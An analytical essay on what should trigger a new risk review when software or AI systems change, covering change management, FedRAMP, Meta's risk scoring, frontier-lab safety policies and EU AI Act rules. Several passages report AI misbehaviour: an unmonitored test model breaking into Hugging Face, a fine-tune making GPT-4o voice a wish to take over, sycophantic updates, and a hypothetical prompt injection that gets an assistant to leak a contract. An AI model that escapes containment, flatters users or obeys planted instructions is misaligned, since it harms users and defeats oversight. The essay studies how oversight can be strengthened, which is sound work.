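Microsoft asks for threat modeling before a new product or feature ships. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* does not define when an existing feature needs another round, but its method suggests a test. Reviewers list their security assumptions, such as that all signed-in users mean well, and consider what would happen if each were false. A later screener could check whether a proposed change breaks any assumption on that list. If the document assistant's reviewers had written "the user reads every output before anyone else does", the email tool would break that assumption.

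Many IT departments sort changes into three kinds. Standard changes are routine and well understood, so managers approve them once, as a type. Normal changes need approval one by one, and emergency changes go through a faster process with the paperwork afterward. Approving a type of change once saves a lot of effort, but it is safe only if the change does the same thing every time. Meta draws a similar line for its own code. Adams and colleagues explain that a fully specified automatic rewrite, such as reorganizing a program's import statements, can skip individual review once somebody has vetted the rewrite itself. Each edit produced by a language model has to pass its own check, because the output varies. By that reasoning, a new version of an AI model is not a standard change, even for a firm that has installed ten earlier versions without trouble.

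The US government has recently moved away from approving changes in advance. FedRAMP, the program that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, used to require providers to request permission for significant changes. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced in February that they could notify the government instead, and gave the old requirement as one of the biggest reasons why companies built separate government versions of their services. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), which existing providers must follow from January 2027, subject to grace periods, the provider sorts its own changes:

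| Category | Notice the provider must give | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | None | Ordinary software patches |
| Adaptive | Within 10 business days after finishing | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal customer data to new services |
| Transformative | 30 and 10 business days before starting, then again afterward | Adding an AI capability that affects federal customer data in a different way |

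A change that would move the service into another certification class needs a new assessment. A significant change that fits no other category counts as adaptive.

In the AI examples, a change's category depends on what happens to the data. If an agency used the document assistant, adding a tool that emailed the agency's documents would probably be transformative, and the agency would have about six weeks' warning. Adding another model inside the same service would be adaptive, and the agency might not learn of it until two weeks afterward. This division is sensible for leaks, but it works less well for changes in behavior like those in GPT-4o and GPT-5, where the data went to the same place as before but the answers were very different.

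FedRAMP has defined a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". The provider therefore has to judge the likely effect before examining the change, and a provider with a clean record can misclassify a change and proceed. Providers must keep records of these judgments, which FedRAMP may ask to see, and a provider under a corrective action plan may have to go back to seeking approval in advance.

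### Do approval gates prevent failures?

FedRAMP's change of policy would be easy to defend if advance approval did little to prevent harm. The best-known evidence comes from a large annual survey by DORA, a research group at Google that studies how organizations build and release software. According to the *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019), more than 31,000 professionals took part over six years, though DORA introduced its current measures of change approval only in the 2019 round.

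In DORA's *Survey Questions*, respondents rate how far they agree that an external body, such as a board or a manager, must approve changes before deployment. The researchers sorted respondents into four performance groups by how often they released software, how long changes took to reach users, what share of changes failed and how long recovery took. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* reports that respondents whose organizations required formal approval by an outside board or senior manager were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest group. The researchers found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. They did find support for the idea that extra approvals slow releases down, so that firms release larger batches less often and more of them fail. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group.

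The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against boards than it appears. DORA counts speed as part of performance, and waiting for a board takes time, so organizations with boards would score worse even if the boards worked perfectly. The survey also measured everything at once, so it can't show whether boards cause poor performance or result from it. A firm may set up a board because its changes keep failing. Firms with more than 5,000 employees performed worse than smaller ones, and they may also be more likely to have boards. DORA thinks heavy processes are part of the reason large firms do worse, but the age and complexity of those firms' systems could explain both the boards and the worse performance. DORA also recruited its sample through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, mostly among people who already knew its preferred methods.

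The lack of a link between approvals and failures matters more for this question, but failures were measured crudely. Respondents placed their failure rate in one of six bands, the best of which ran from 0 to 15%, so a firm whose board cut failures from 12% to 6% would have stayed in the same band. A change also counted as failed only if it degraded the service and needed a fix. An assistant that gave dangerous advice without disrupting the service would not have been counted.

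Two other sources support DORA's findings but are not conclusive. *The New Change Management*, from the market research firm Forrester, found no correlation between sending every change to a board and better availability or fewer failures, though effective change management in general correlated strongly with availability. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) describes a review by Britain's financial regulator of about a million changes. Boards approved more than 90% of the major ones, and at some firms they rejected none in 2019. This suggests rubber-stamping, but approval rates might also be high because teams fix obvious problems before they apply to avoid facing the board twice.

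There is fairly good evidence that having a general board consider every change adds delay and catches little. There is much less evidence about targeted reviews, such as a security engineer spending a week on one risky feature. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* lists "treating all changes equally" as a common mistake and recommends picking out high-risk changes early so that they get more scrutiny. An organization that follows this advice still needs a way to tell which changes are high-risk.

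### Scoring code changes by machine

Meta has gone further than most firms in using software to identify risky changes. It used to stop most releases during busy periods such as Black Friday. Abreu and colleagues describe how its method developed. At first, release engineers decided what could go out, but this became impossible as the company grew. Experts then listed sensitive parts of the code and froze any change that touched them. The list needed constant upkeep and blocked harmless edits, such as adding a comment to a listed file. Finally, Meta trained statistical models on past changes and the severe incidents they had caused. Severe incidents include outages and serious privacy and security problems.

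The best model in their tests was a language model fine-tuned on that history. The test set had 181,052 changes, of which 305 caused severe incidents. Holding back the 10% that the model scored as riskiest would have caught 42.3% of those incidents, about one and a half times as many as with the simpler model in use at the time. Meta would have held about 18,100 changes to stop 129 incidents, or roughly 140 changes for each one, and would have missed the other 176. Of the held changes, 0.7% would have caused an incident, compared with 0.1% of the rest. With the costs in the earlier worked example, a review was worthwhile when the chance of an incident was above 0.4%, so it would be worthwhile for the held group but not for the rest.

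These results came from past data, but Meta has acted on them. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) credits the risk score with helping the company eliminate major code freezes.

A language model that has not been trained on past incidents does much worse. Before fine-tuning, the models that Abreu and colleagues tried caught fewer incidents than the simple statistical model at every cut-off. At Amazon, Kurup and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose model from 2025, the code change, its description, some background on the business and six labeled examples. It caught 78% of the risky changes, almost the same share as their trained model, but only 16% of its alarms were correct, compared with 93% for the trained model. Newer models may do better, but a firm that doesn't check a general model's answers against a record of real incidents can't tell how many risky changes it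 misses or how many of its alarms are false.

Good predictors differ between firms. The same study found that the number of changed lines was a poor predictor at Amazon, but it cites large earlier studies in which the size of a change was among the strongest predictors. A company that borrows another's scoring rule should test it on its own incidents first.

Meta now also uses its risk score to release some code without human review. The system that Adams and colleagues built had reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them when they wrote. By default, a change written by an engineer qualifies only if it scores among the safest 5%. Changes from automated tools qualify if they score among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if Meta has approved the tool based on its record. Each set of instructions for Meta's AI coding tool must have gone 60 days without causing an incident. A second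 AI model also checks the code, and a person takes over if it finds any sign of risk.

Changes that went through Meta's system caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. Most of that gap could come from selection, since the system accepts only changes that already look safe. A comparison with similar changes that people had reviewed would be more informative. Meta also doubled the share of changes that could qualify, from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, and saw no sign of harm. But the published incident rate combines all the changes, so it might hardly rise even if the newly admitted ones were several times as risky as the rest. According to a footnote, experts examined every incident and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer", which seems to mean that the human reviews Meta gave up would have missed them too.

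### From code to products

Meta is applying the same idea to product risk reviews, where a mistake can harm a teenager or leak private messages. Judging by Protti's account, AI has taken over the first pass in most of these reviews since NPR reported on the plan in May 2025.

The success of automated code review is only weak evidence that automated product review will work. Meta's code models learned from thousands of incidents that engineers had traced to particular changes. There seems to be no comparable record for product harms, and Meta does not appear to have published error rates for its automated product reviews, though it has for code.

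The code models read the change itself, so an engineer cannot lower the score by calling a rewrite a small fix. The product-review AI that NPR described relies on the team's own answers to a questionnaire, so its result can depend on who fills in the form, just as GitLab's software for adding up scores would give the email tool either 15 or 11. A better model could spot contradictions in the answers or ask follow-up questions. It could also examine the product directly if the company gave it access to the code, the prompts and a working copy.

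It makes sense to automate some of this work, because a human reviewer with hundreds of forms may also accept the answers without checking them, and software at least applies the same standard each time. But under Meta's arrangement, the experts mostly see the features that the AI's first pass sends them. If the AI wrongly treats a feature as familiar, nobody is likely to correct the mistake until something goes wrong. Meta could estimate how often this happens by having people fully review a random sample of the features the AI cleared.

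## What do AI laboratories say triggers a new evaluation?

Laboratories that train the most capable AI models publish policies on testing them for severe risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. These tests, called evaluations, are one part of a risk review. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies as they stood in December 2025. Nine of them deal with when or how often the company will evaluate its models.

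A laboratory can run a changed model through a set of test questions and measure the result, so it relies less on the product team's description of the change than a firm that screens with questionnaires. It still has to decide which changes need testing.

### OpenAI's testing scope

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers changes in more detail than the other policies. Version 2, dated April 15, 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

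OpenAI sets two thresholds for each kind of capability. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by giving people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and it must also have them while developing a Critical one.

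OpenAI records its test results in a Capabilities Report and explains in a Safeguards Report how severe harm could occur and what would prevent it. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, examines both reports and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leaders, who make the decision.

Under the heading "Testing scope", OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. It gives four examples:

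- every frontier model, meaning one of its most advanced models, that it plans to release outside the company
- an agentic system, meaning one that carries out tasks on its own, if it substantially extends what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, publishing its weights or adding "significant new features", if the change makes either report "no longer reasonably applicable"
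- an incremental update or a distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

According to a footnote, if OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or quantizes a model that did not reach High, the new model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. (Quantizing means storing a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run.) When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision.

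The presumption is reasonable for distilling and quantizing, which companies do mostly to save money and which tend to make a model slightly weaker. It is harder to defend for fine-tuning, because companies usually fine-tune a model to make it better at something.

### Is the 2025 text still in force?

OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026, that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building.

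OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for its April 2025 framework by early December 2026, so the triggers in that framework are probably still in force. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's Astra model Critical for cybersecurity under the framework on September 1. Four weeks later, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, while it was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices.

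OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Before employees use a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitoring can detect unsafe actions. Before a public release, it runs more tests and examines the alerts from employee use. OpenAI said it had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

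This kind of trigger is hard to dispute because a model either moves to the next stage or doesn't, so nobody has to judge whether a change is significant. A newly trained version presumably starts again at the first stage. But a model already in public use has no further stage to enter, so if OpenAI gives it a new tool or system prompt, something else has to trigger the review.

The footnote on derived models also matters less than it did in 2025. EconoTimes reported in the same month that OpenAI had rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. The footnote's presumption applies only to models derived from a model rated below High, so it does not cover models distilled from either of these.

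A model already rated Critical for cybersecurity has no higher cybersecurity threshold to reach. If a Safeguards Report already covers the Critical risks, a later update that makes the model even better at hacking doesn't clearly meet OpenAI's general rule. The update would have to qualify under the fourth example, as an unexpectedly significant gain.

### Testing for a gain that nobody expects

The rule in the fourth example is circular. OpenAI has committed in writing to run its automated tests on every model the framework covers. The framework covers an incremental update if the update brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability, but OpenAI needs test results to know how large the gain is. If everyone expects an update to be minor, the rule gives nobody a reason to test it, so a large gain would go unnoticed.

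OpenAI's expectations have been wrong before. It expected the April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle, but had to withdraw it within days. More seriously, in July 2026 an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. This decision concerned monitoring rather than evaluation, but the reasoning was circular in the same way, because OpenAI relied on a forecast of the model's abilities to decide whether to apply a check that might have shown the forecast was too low.

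OpenAI can learn about a gain before it runs a new risk evaluation. Engineers run ordinary benchmarks on a new version, employees try it, and the amount of extra training gives some idea of what to expect. A model that suddenly becomes much better at programming has probably become better at hacking too. The rule is workable if "unexpectedly significant" means surprising in light of these first results, but it then depends on dangerous skills rising together with ordinary ones. That is likely for a general improvement but less likely for a fine-tune on one narrow subject.

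A simpler solution is to run the automated tests on every update. Under the cost rule, they pay for themselves whenever *p* is above *C* ÷ (*L* × *d*). Suppose a severe harm would cost $200 billion, the tests have a one in ten chance of leading OpenAI to prevent it, and running them costs $20,000. The break-even value of *p* is then

20,000 ÷ (200,000,000,000 × 0.1) = 0.000001

or one in a million. Nobody can forecast an update well enough to be sure that the chance of a dangerous surprise is lower than that. For a $2 million study by outside experts with the same chance of preventing the harm, the break-even value is one in 10,000, and it becomes reasonable to be selective.

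The cost and the chance of prevention are invented, and *L* here includes harm to everyone, not just the company. Running the tests more often also wouldn't help with harms they don't measure, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

OpenAI already has most of what it would need to evaluate updates that its framework doesn't cover. It distinguishes "scalable evaluations", which are automated and have warning levels set in advance, from "deep dives" such as expert testing and laboratory studies. It developed scalable evaluations partly because it now releases models more often. It may well run them on updates outside the framework, but its written policy doesn't commit it to that.

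OpenAI's tests also leave some margin for small changes. The company tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the highest settings and the best available supporting software. If a model stays below a threshold under those conditions, an ordinary change to its prompt or tools is unlikely to push it over. But this margin shrinks over time because people keep finding better ways to use the same model. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is a reason to repeat the tests even when the model has not changed.

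### Updating a report after release

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI says the older framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The new one has more specific rules about what happens after release.

OpenAI writes a Model Report on each covered model's risks and safeguards. If the model is subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will reassess the risks and update the report, as appropriate, when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting those risks "has been materially undermined". Its three examples are further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a use or an integration into OpenAI's own systems that materially increases risk, and a serious incident.

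This improves on looking at capability alone, because connecting a model to an email system could undermine the case for releasing it even though the model has gained no new capability. OpenAI also says that when it accepts a model's risks, it records the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold. A screener could use that list in the same way as Microsoft's list of security assumptions. The phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" is a weakness, because somebody must already have noticed a problem.

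A check at fixed intervals does not depend on anyone noticing. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of three situations:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code

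The second exception is easy to understand, since there is little point in rewriting a report on a model that is about to be replaced, although customers may keep using the old model for a long time. The first is more troubling. Suppose OpenAI had connected a model to a dozen new services over six months without retraining it. The model's capabilities would be the same, so OpenAI could skip the update if the exception were read literally. It would still have to act if it had reason to think the connections had increased the risk, but scheduled checks are meant to find risks that nobody has noticed.

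The check also covers only the most capable models, which are not always the ones most people use. In April 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, but OpenAI named o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models in its framework that month.

Apart from full assessments, OpenAI may run lighter tests at what it calls trigger points, to find out whether a model needs more safeguards or a new report. These points include the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run these tests, so it remains free to skip them. Testing at every release would solve the circularity problem, because anyone can see when a release happens.

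### Triggers at other laboratories

METR's December 2025 comparison quotes the triggers of several other companies. Some, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have since revised their policies, so the quotations below show the wording as of December 2025.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2, had the most precise trigger. Staff made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model qualified if it had a fourfold increase in effective compute or had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training method. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, though a designated officer could order a comprehensive assessment at any time.

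The best part of this rule is its baseline, the last model that Anthropic had fully assessed. Suppose Anthropic had trained three models after that one, each with 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before. None would be near four times its immediate predecessor, but the increases over the baseline would be 1.6, 2.56 and about 4.1 times, so the third would trigger an assessment. A company that compares each version only with the previous one can keep making small changes indefinitely without a review. OpenAI's framework does not specify which earlier version an update's gain is measured from.

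Anthropic acknowledged that it used the six-month condition as a substitute because it had no metric for how much these improvements added. The drawback is that a model may change very little or a great deal in six months, and the faster progress gets, the more it can change in that time.

Both conditions lapsed in 2026, when Anthropic replaced that version of its policy. Its recent assessments are risk reports. METR has reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report, along with a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

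Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0, required a risk assessment for the first external release of each new frontier model. Later versions of a model needed another one only if they had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". DeepMind checked for these with capability tests, including automated benchmarks, at points such as the end of a training run. This approach comes closest to solving the circularity problem, because it is easy to tell when a training run has finished, and inexpensive tests at that point can show whether the model needs a fuller assessment. It is less useful for a new tool or a rewritten system prompt, since neither involves a training run. The commitment also lapsed once DeepMind had retired the model or released a more capable one.

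Amazon's policy was to re-evaluate a released model before any major update that "could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". This wording means Amazon doesn't need to know that a gain has occurred before testing for one, although somebody must still decide beforehand which updates are major. Meta first tested an early version of a model, then tested further if it did well enough in risky areas. Microsoft's tests, like OpenAI's, were meant to find the most a model could do, if necessary by connecting it to the tools that most improved its performance. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter for the risk of losing control of them, and sooner if performance had risen sixfold. It regarded computing power as a possible indicator of performance.

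xAI took a different approach and set numerical limits. Before deployment, a system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its rate of dishonesty on a benchmark called MASK had to be below one half. But METR's comparison lists no rule from xAI on when or how often to evaluate. A limit applies only when somebody takes a measurement. The faulty code update that led Grok to praise Hitler in July 2025 altered a system that was already public, and a limit checked only at the original deployment would not have applied to it.

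### Five types of trigger

The laboratories' triggers fall into five types, each of which misses a different group of changes.

| Type | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Anthropic's former fourfold rule | Gains from prompts, tools and post-training that use little computing power |
| Capability | Google DeepMind's "material increase in performance" | A model that is no more capable but behaves worse |
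| Elapsed time | Naver's quarterly evaluations | Harm that happens before the next date |
| Deployment change | OpenAI's "significant new features" | A changed model inside a product that looks the same |
| Judgment | The Safety Advisory Group's decisions on unclear cases | Changes that nobody brings to the group |

Compute is the easiest trigger to measure and the least open to dispute, but it has become a poorer guide to a model's capabilities. OpenAI noted in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before.

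A trigger based on capability can miss a change in a model's behavior, as the GPT-4o update shows. OpenAI released the update nine days after the date on its new framework, and the framework's testing scope did not clearly require an evaluation. The update made the model more flattering but no more capable of building a weapon. OpenAI had also decided to handle persuasion risks outside the framework because they did not meet its definition of severe harm. Google DeepMind tracked harmful manipulation as a risk, and OpenAI's 2026 document also lists it. But OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

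A time trigger is slow. If a harmful change is equally likely on any day, an average of three months will pass before the next six-monthly check, or about six weeks before the next quarterly one. Users noticed the problems with GPT-4o and Grok within days or hours. Regular checks are much better suited to harms that develop quietly, like the exposed Google keys, and they also cover changes that no one inside the company proposed.

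Deployment triggers are the only ones based directly on what a model is connected to and who can use it. These conditions can matter as much as the model itself. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, it described what the model could do "with the right tools and access". The difficulty is that the word "significant" lets whoever describes the change decide whether it needs a new evaluation.

Only judgment can trigger an evaluation of something no one foresaw when writing the policy. It works only if doubtful cases reach someone with the authority to order a test. OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was off about the GPT-4o update, but the company launched it anyway.

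Most laboratories combine several types of trigger. If five triggers each caught 30% of dangerous changes independently, together they would catch 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 83%. But combining them helps less than this because capability, deployment and judgment triggers tend to miss the same changes. A team that regards its change as minor will not expect a gain in capability, call the feature significant or ask the committee. Compute and elapsed time are cruder triggers, but they do not depend on the team's opinion, so they are worth keeping as a backstop.

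### Which trigger would catch the email tool?

The company that wants its document assistant to send email has probably built the product on a laboratory's model. If so, the laboratory's policy doesn't bind the company. But suppose a laboratory makes the assistant itself.

A compute trigger would miss the email tool, because adding it involves no training. A capability trigger would probably miss it too, because the laboratory would check for new capabilities by testing the model, which is the same, even though someone could call sending email a meaningful new capability. OpenAI's six-monthly check might come months after the launch, and the first exception would then apply, since the model's capabilities would not have changed.

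OpenAI's deployment trigger comes closest to covering the email tool. The tool could well count as a significant new feature, but it would also have to make the Capabilities Report or the Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applicable. Those reports deal with weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. If a stranger tricked the assistant into forwarding a confidential contract, the leak could seriously damage one customer but would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

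The tool might qualify in one case, if the assistant's Safeguards Report relied on the claim that a misaligned model can't cause harm because it has no access to the necessary output channels. OpenAI lists this claim among the arguments such a report could contain. The ability to send email would weaken it, so OpenAI would have to look again. But that review would be about a model that misbehaves by itself, and the likelier danger is an outsider who hides instructions in a document.

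The 2026 document sets a lower threshold. It covers integrations that materially increase the risk of harms, including losses of more than $1 billion from a single incident. If one attack could reach 10 million accounts, an average loss of just over $100 per account would be enough. The same tool could therefore be covered at a laboratory with a huge number of users but not at a small firm.

The Safety Advisory Group could step in if asked. But its task in unclear cases is to decide whether the framework for severe harm covers a model, and the framework usually would not cover an ordinary email tool.

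None of the five types of trigger would reliably lead to a review of the email tool. This reflects the policies' limited purpose more than a mistake in them, since the laboratories wrote them mainly to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI notes that its wider safety work deals with many lesser harms. A product team would be wrong to assume that a model's clearance under such a policy also covers whatever the team builds with the model.

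Still, a company could adapt OpenAI's deployment trigger to everyday risks by requiring a new risk review whenever a change makes the last one inapplicable. If the company also kept a written list of the reviewers' assumptions, this rule would probably trigger a new review of the email tool.

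## When does the law treat a changed AI system as needing a new assessment?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have rewritten their own triggers for a new assessment since December 2025, but a laboratory can't rewrite the triggers set by law. Still, the company that changes a product is usually the first to decide whether a legal trigger applies, and several of the most relevant laws have not taken full effect yet.

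| Law | Trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Substantial modification | Applies from December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Under the Code of Practice, a change that undermines the case for accepting a model's risks | Applies since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Substantial modification | Main duties apply from December 11, 2027 |
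| EU and UK data protection law | Likely high risk, or a change in risk | In force |
| California's SB 53 | New or "substantially modified" frontier model | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado's AI law | None comparable, after a 2026 rewrite | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

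The AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements for things such as accuracy, data and human oversight. After a "substantial modification", the system legally counts as new and needs another assessment.

According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a change to a high-risk system already on the market is substantial under the Act if it was not foreseen or planned for in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or modifies the purpose for which the system was assessed. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes this paper.

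That definition doesn't mention risk, which the act defines separately, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, much like *p* and *L* in the cost rule. So a provider who thinks a change has raised the risk still has to work out whether it affects a legal requirement. That is hard now because most of the detailed standards are missing. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one harmonized standard for high-risk AI had appeared by then, on quality management.

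The act is also inconsistent about how certain the provider must be that a change affects compliance. The definition covers a change that does affect it, while the European Commission's *Recital 128* covers any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system or software architecture. The recital's wording is easier to use for screening, because a provider can often see that a change might affect accuracy without testing it. Under the definition, the provider may need to carry out a review to find out whether one is due, which is the same circularity as in OpenAI's framework. A recital helps to interpret the law but cannot override the definition.

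CERRE works through the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyzes video recordings. Taken together, these changes are probably substantial. Several smaller ones are harder to classify:

- The retailer retrains the system on the past year's applications, and its accuracy shifts between demographic groups.
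- Staff lower the cut-off for the shortlist, using a settings page that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying AI model with a newer version that predicts much more or less accurately.

The second change involves no new code or training data, yet it could alter who gets an interview. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office, which helps enforce the act, was still preparing guidelines on which changes require a new assessment. CERRE recommends lists of changes that do and don't, written for engineers as well as lawyers.

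### Changes that the provider planned for

A provider can avoid later assessments by describing future changes in the first one. The act explicitly allows this for systems that keep learning after release. Changes to these systems are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and had them assessed. Medical device regulators have developed the same idea much further.

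For example, a provider might plan to retrain a recruiting system every quarter, as long as its error rates for men and women stay within two percentage points of each other. The provider drafts the plan, and CERRE points out that the provider can choose strategically how broad to make it. A plan that allowed "improvements to the model" would cover almost any change.

Even a good plan covers only the provider's own system. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and the third uses that estimate to decide how readily to sound an alarm afterward. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan assessed in advance, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The third system now receives estimates unlike those its makers tested it on, so it may miss patients who are getting worse. Nobody has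 modified the third system, and the change to the first was probably not substantial.

The definition also leaves unclear whether small changes count together. It measures a change against the initial assessment, which favors counting everything since then, but it refers to "a change" in the singular, which favors judging each one separately. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial change. That check would be unnecessary if the law already clearly required providers to count the updates together.

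### Systems that were on the market first

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules shortly before they were due to apply in August 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the AI Act, such as recruitment and education, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

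A system already on the market by the relevant date stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. If a vendor sells one copy of a recruiting system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type for years without a conformity assessment. The main exception is for systems meant for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design has not changed.

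If a change to one of these older systems counts as minor, the vendor stays exempt from the whole high-risk regime, not just from repeating an assessment. The omnibus is somewhat unclear about minor redesigns, because one sentence grants the exemption as long as the design "remains unchanged", while another ends it only when there is a "significant change". The original act explains that a significant change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But providers identify a substantial modification by comparing the system with its initial conformity assessment, and these systems never had one.

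### When a modified model becomes a new model

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. These rules cover when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties, not when a changed system needs a new assessment. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission set the threshold at a modification that uses one third of the computing power used to train the original model. The Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers will reach this threshold only in exceptional circumstances.

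A rough calculation shows how exceptional. Suppose a laboratory trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a customer fine-tunes it on 10 million. The computing power per token is about the same in both cases, so the customer has used

10,000,000 ÷ 15,000,000,000,000 = 0.00007%

of the original amount. The customer would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. The fine-tuning on insecure code that made GPT-4o express a wish to take over the world used only thousands of examples.

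The threshold is a reasonable way to avoid burdening every small firm that adapts a model, but staying below it does not show that a firm's version is safe. The firm may also have duties under other parts of the act. For example, a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system because of the new purpose, even if it never retrains the model.

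The laboratory that made the model has no such threshold. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that any further training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. An update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users would therefore leave it legally the same model, no matter how much its behavior changed.

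A report by the EU's Joint Research Centre considers measuring behavior instead, by comparing the two versions' capabilities or their answers to individual questions (similar to the measure *D* described earlier). It also considers using indirect signs from the modification process. Comparing answers would catch some small fine-tunes that have large effects, but it would take more work than counting computing power, and the result would depend on the questions chosen.

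### Updating a report under the Code of Practice

Because a laboratory's updates don't create a new model, the EU relies on other duties to keep risk assessments current. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers of the most capable models can meet these duties. European Parliament Research notes that following the code, unlike following a harmonized standard, doesn't give a company a legal presumption of compliance.

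Under the code, a signatory must update its Model Report on the same grounds as in OpenAI's framework, but the code lists broader examples of what can undermine the case for accepting a model's risks. These include material changes in the model's propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (the tools and access it has), and better evaluation methods that cast doubt on old results. If the company is changing the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

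A signatory also updates the report for its most capable models every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. New connections to other services would therefore rule out this exception, though perhaps not under OpenAI's narrower wording.

Another exception applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For each type of severe risk, the provider has to show three things:

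- it does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the harm to come about
- the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin
- no known difference in design, behavior, tools or safeguards could be expected to raise the risk

A newer model can serve as the reference only if it has been through the full assessment, which prevents gradual drift as Anthropic's former baseline did. The code leaves a gap for models released before July 2025, which can qualify without a full assessment under the code, provided there is no other reason to think their risks unacceptable. The benchmarks also compare skills more readily than behavior, so a provider would need another way to find out that a model had become more willing to deceive people.

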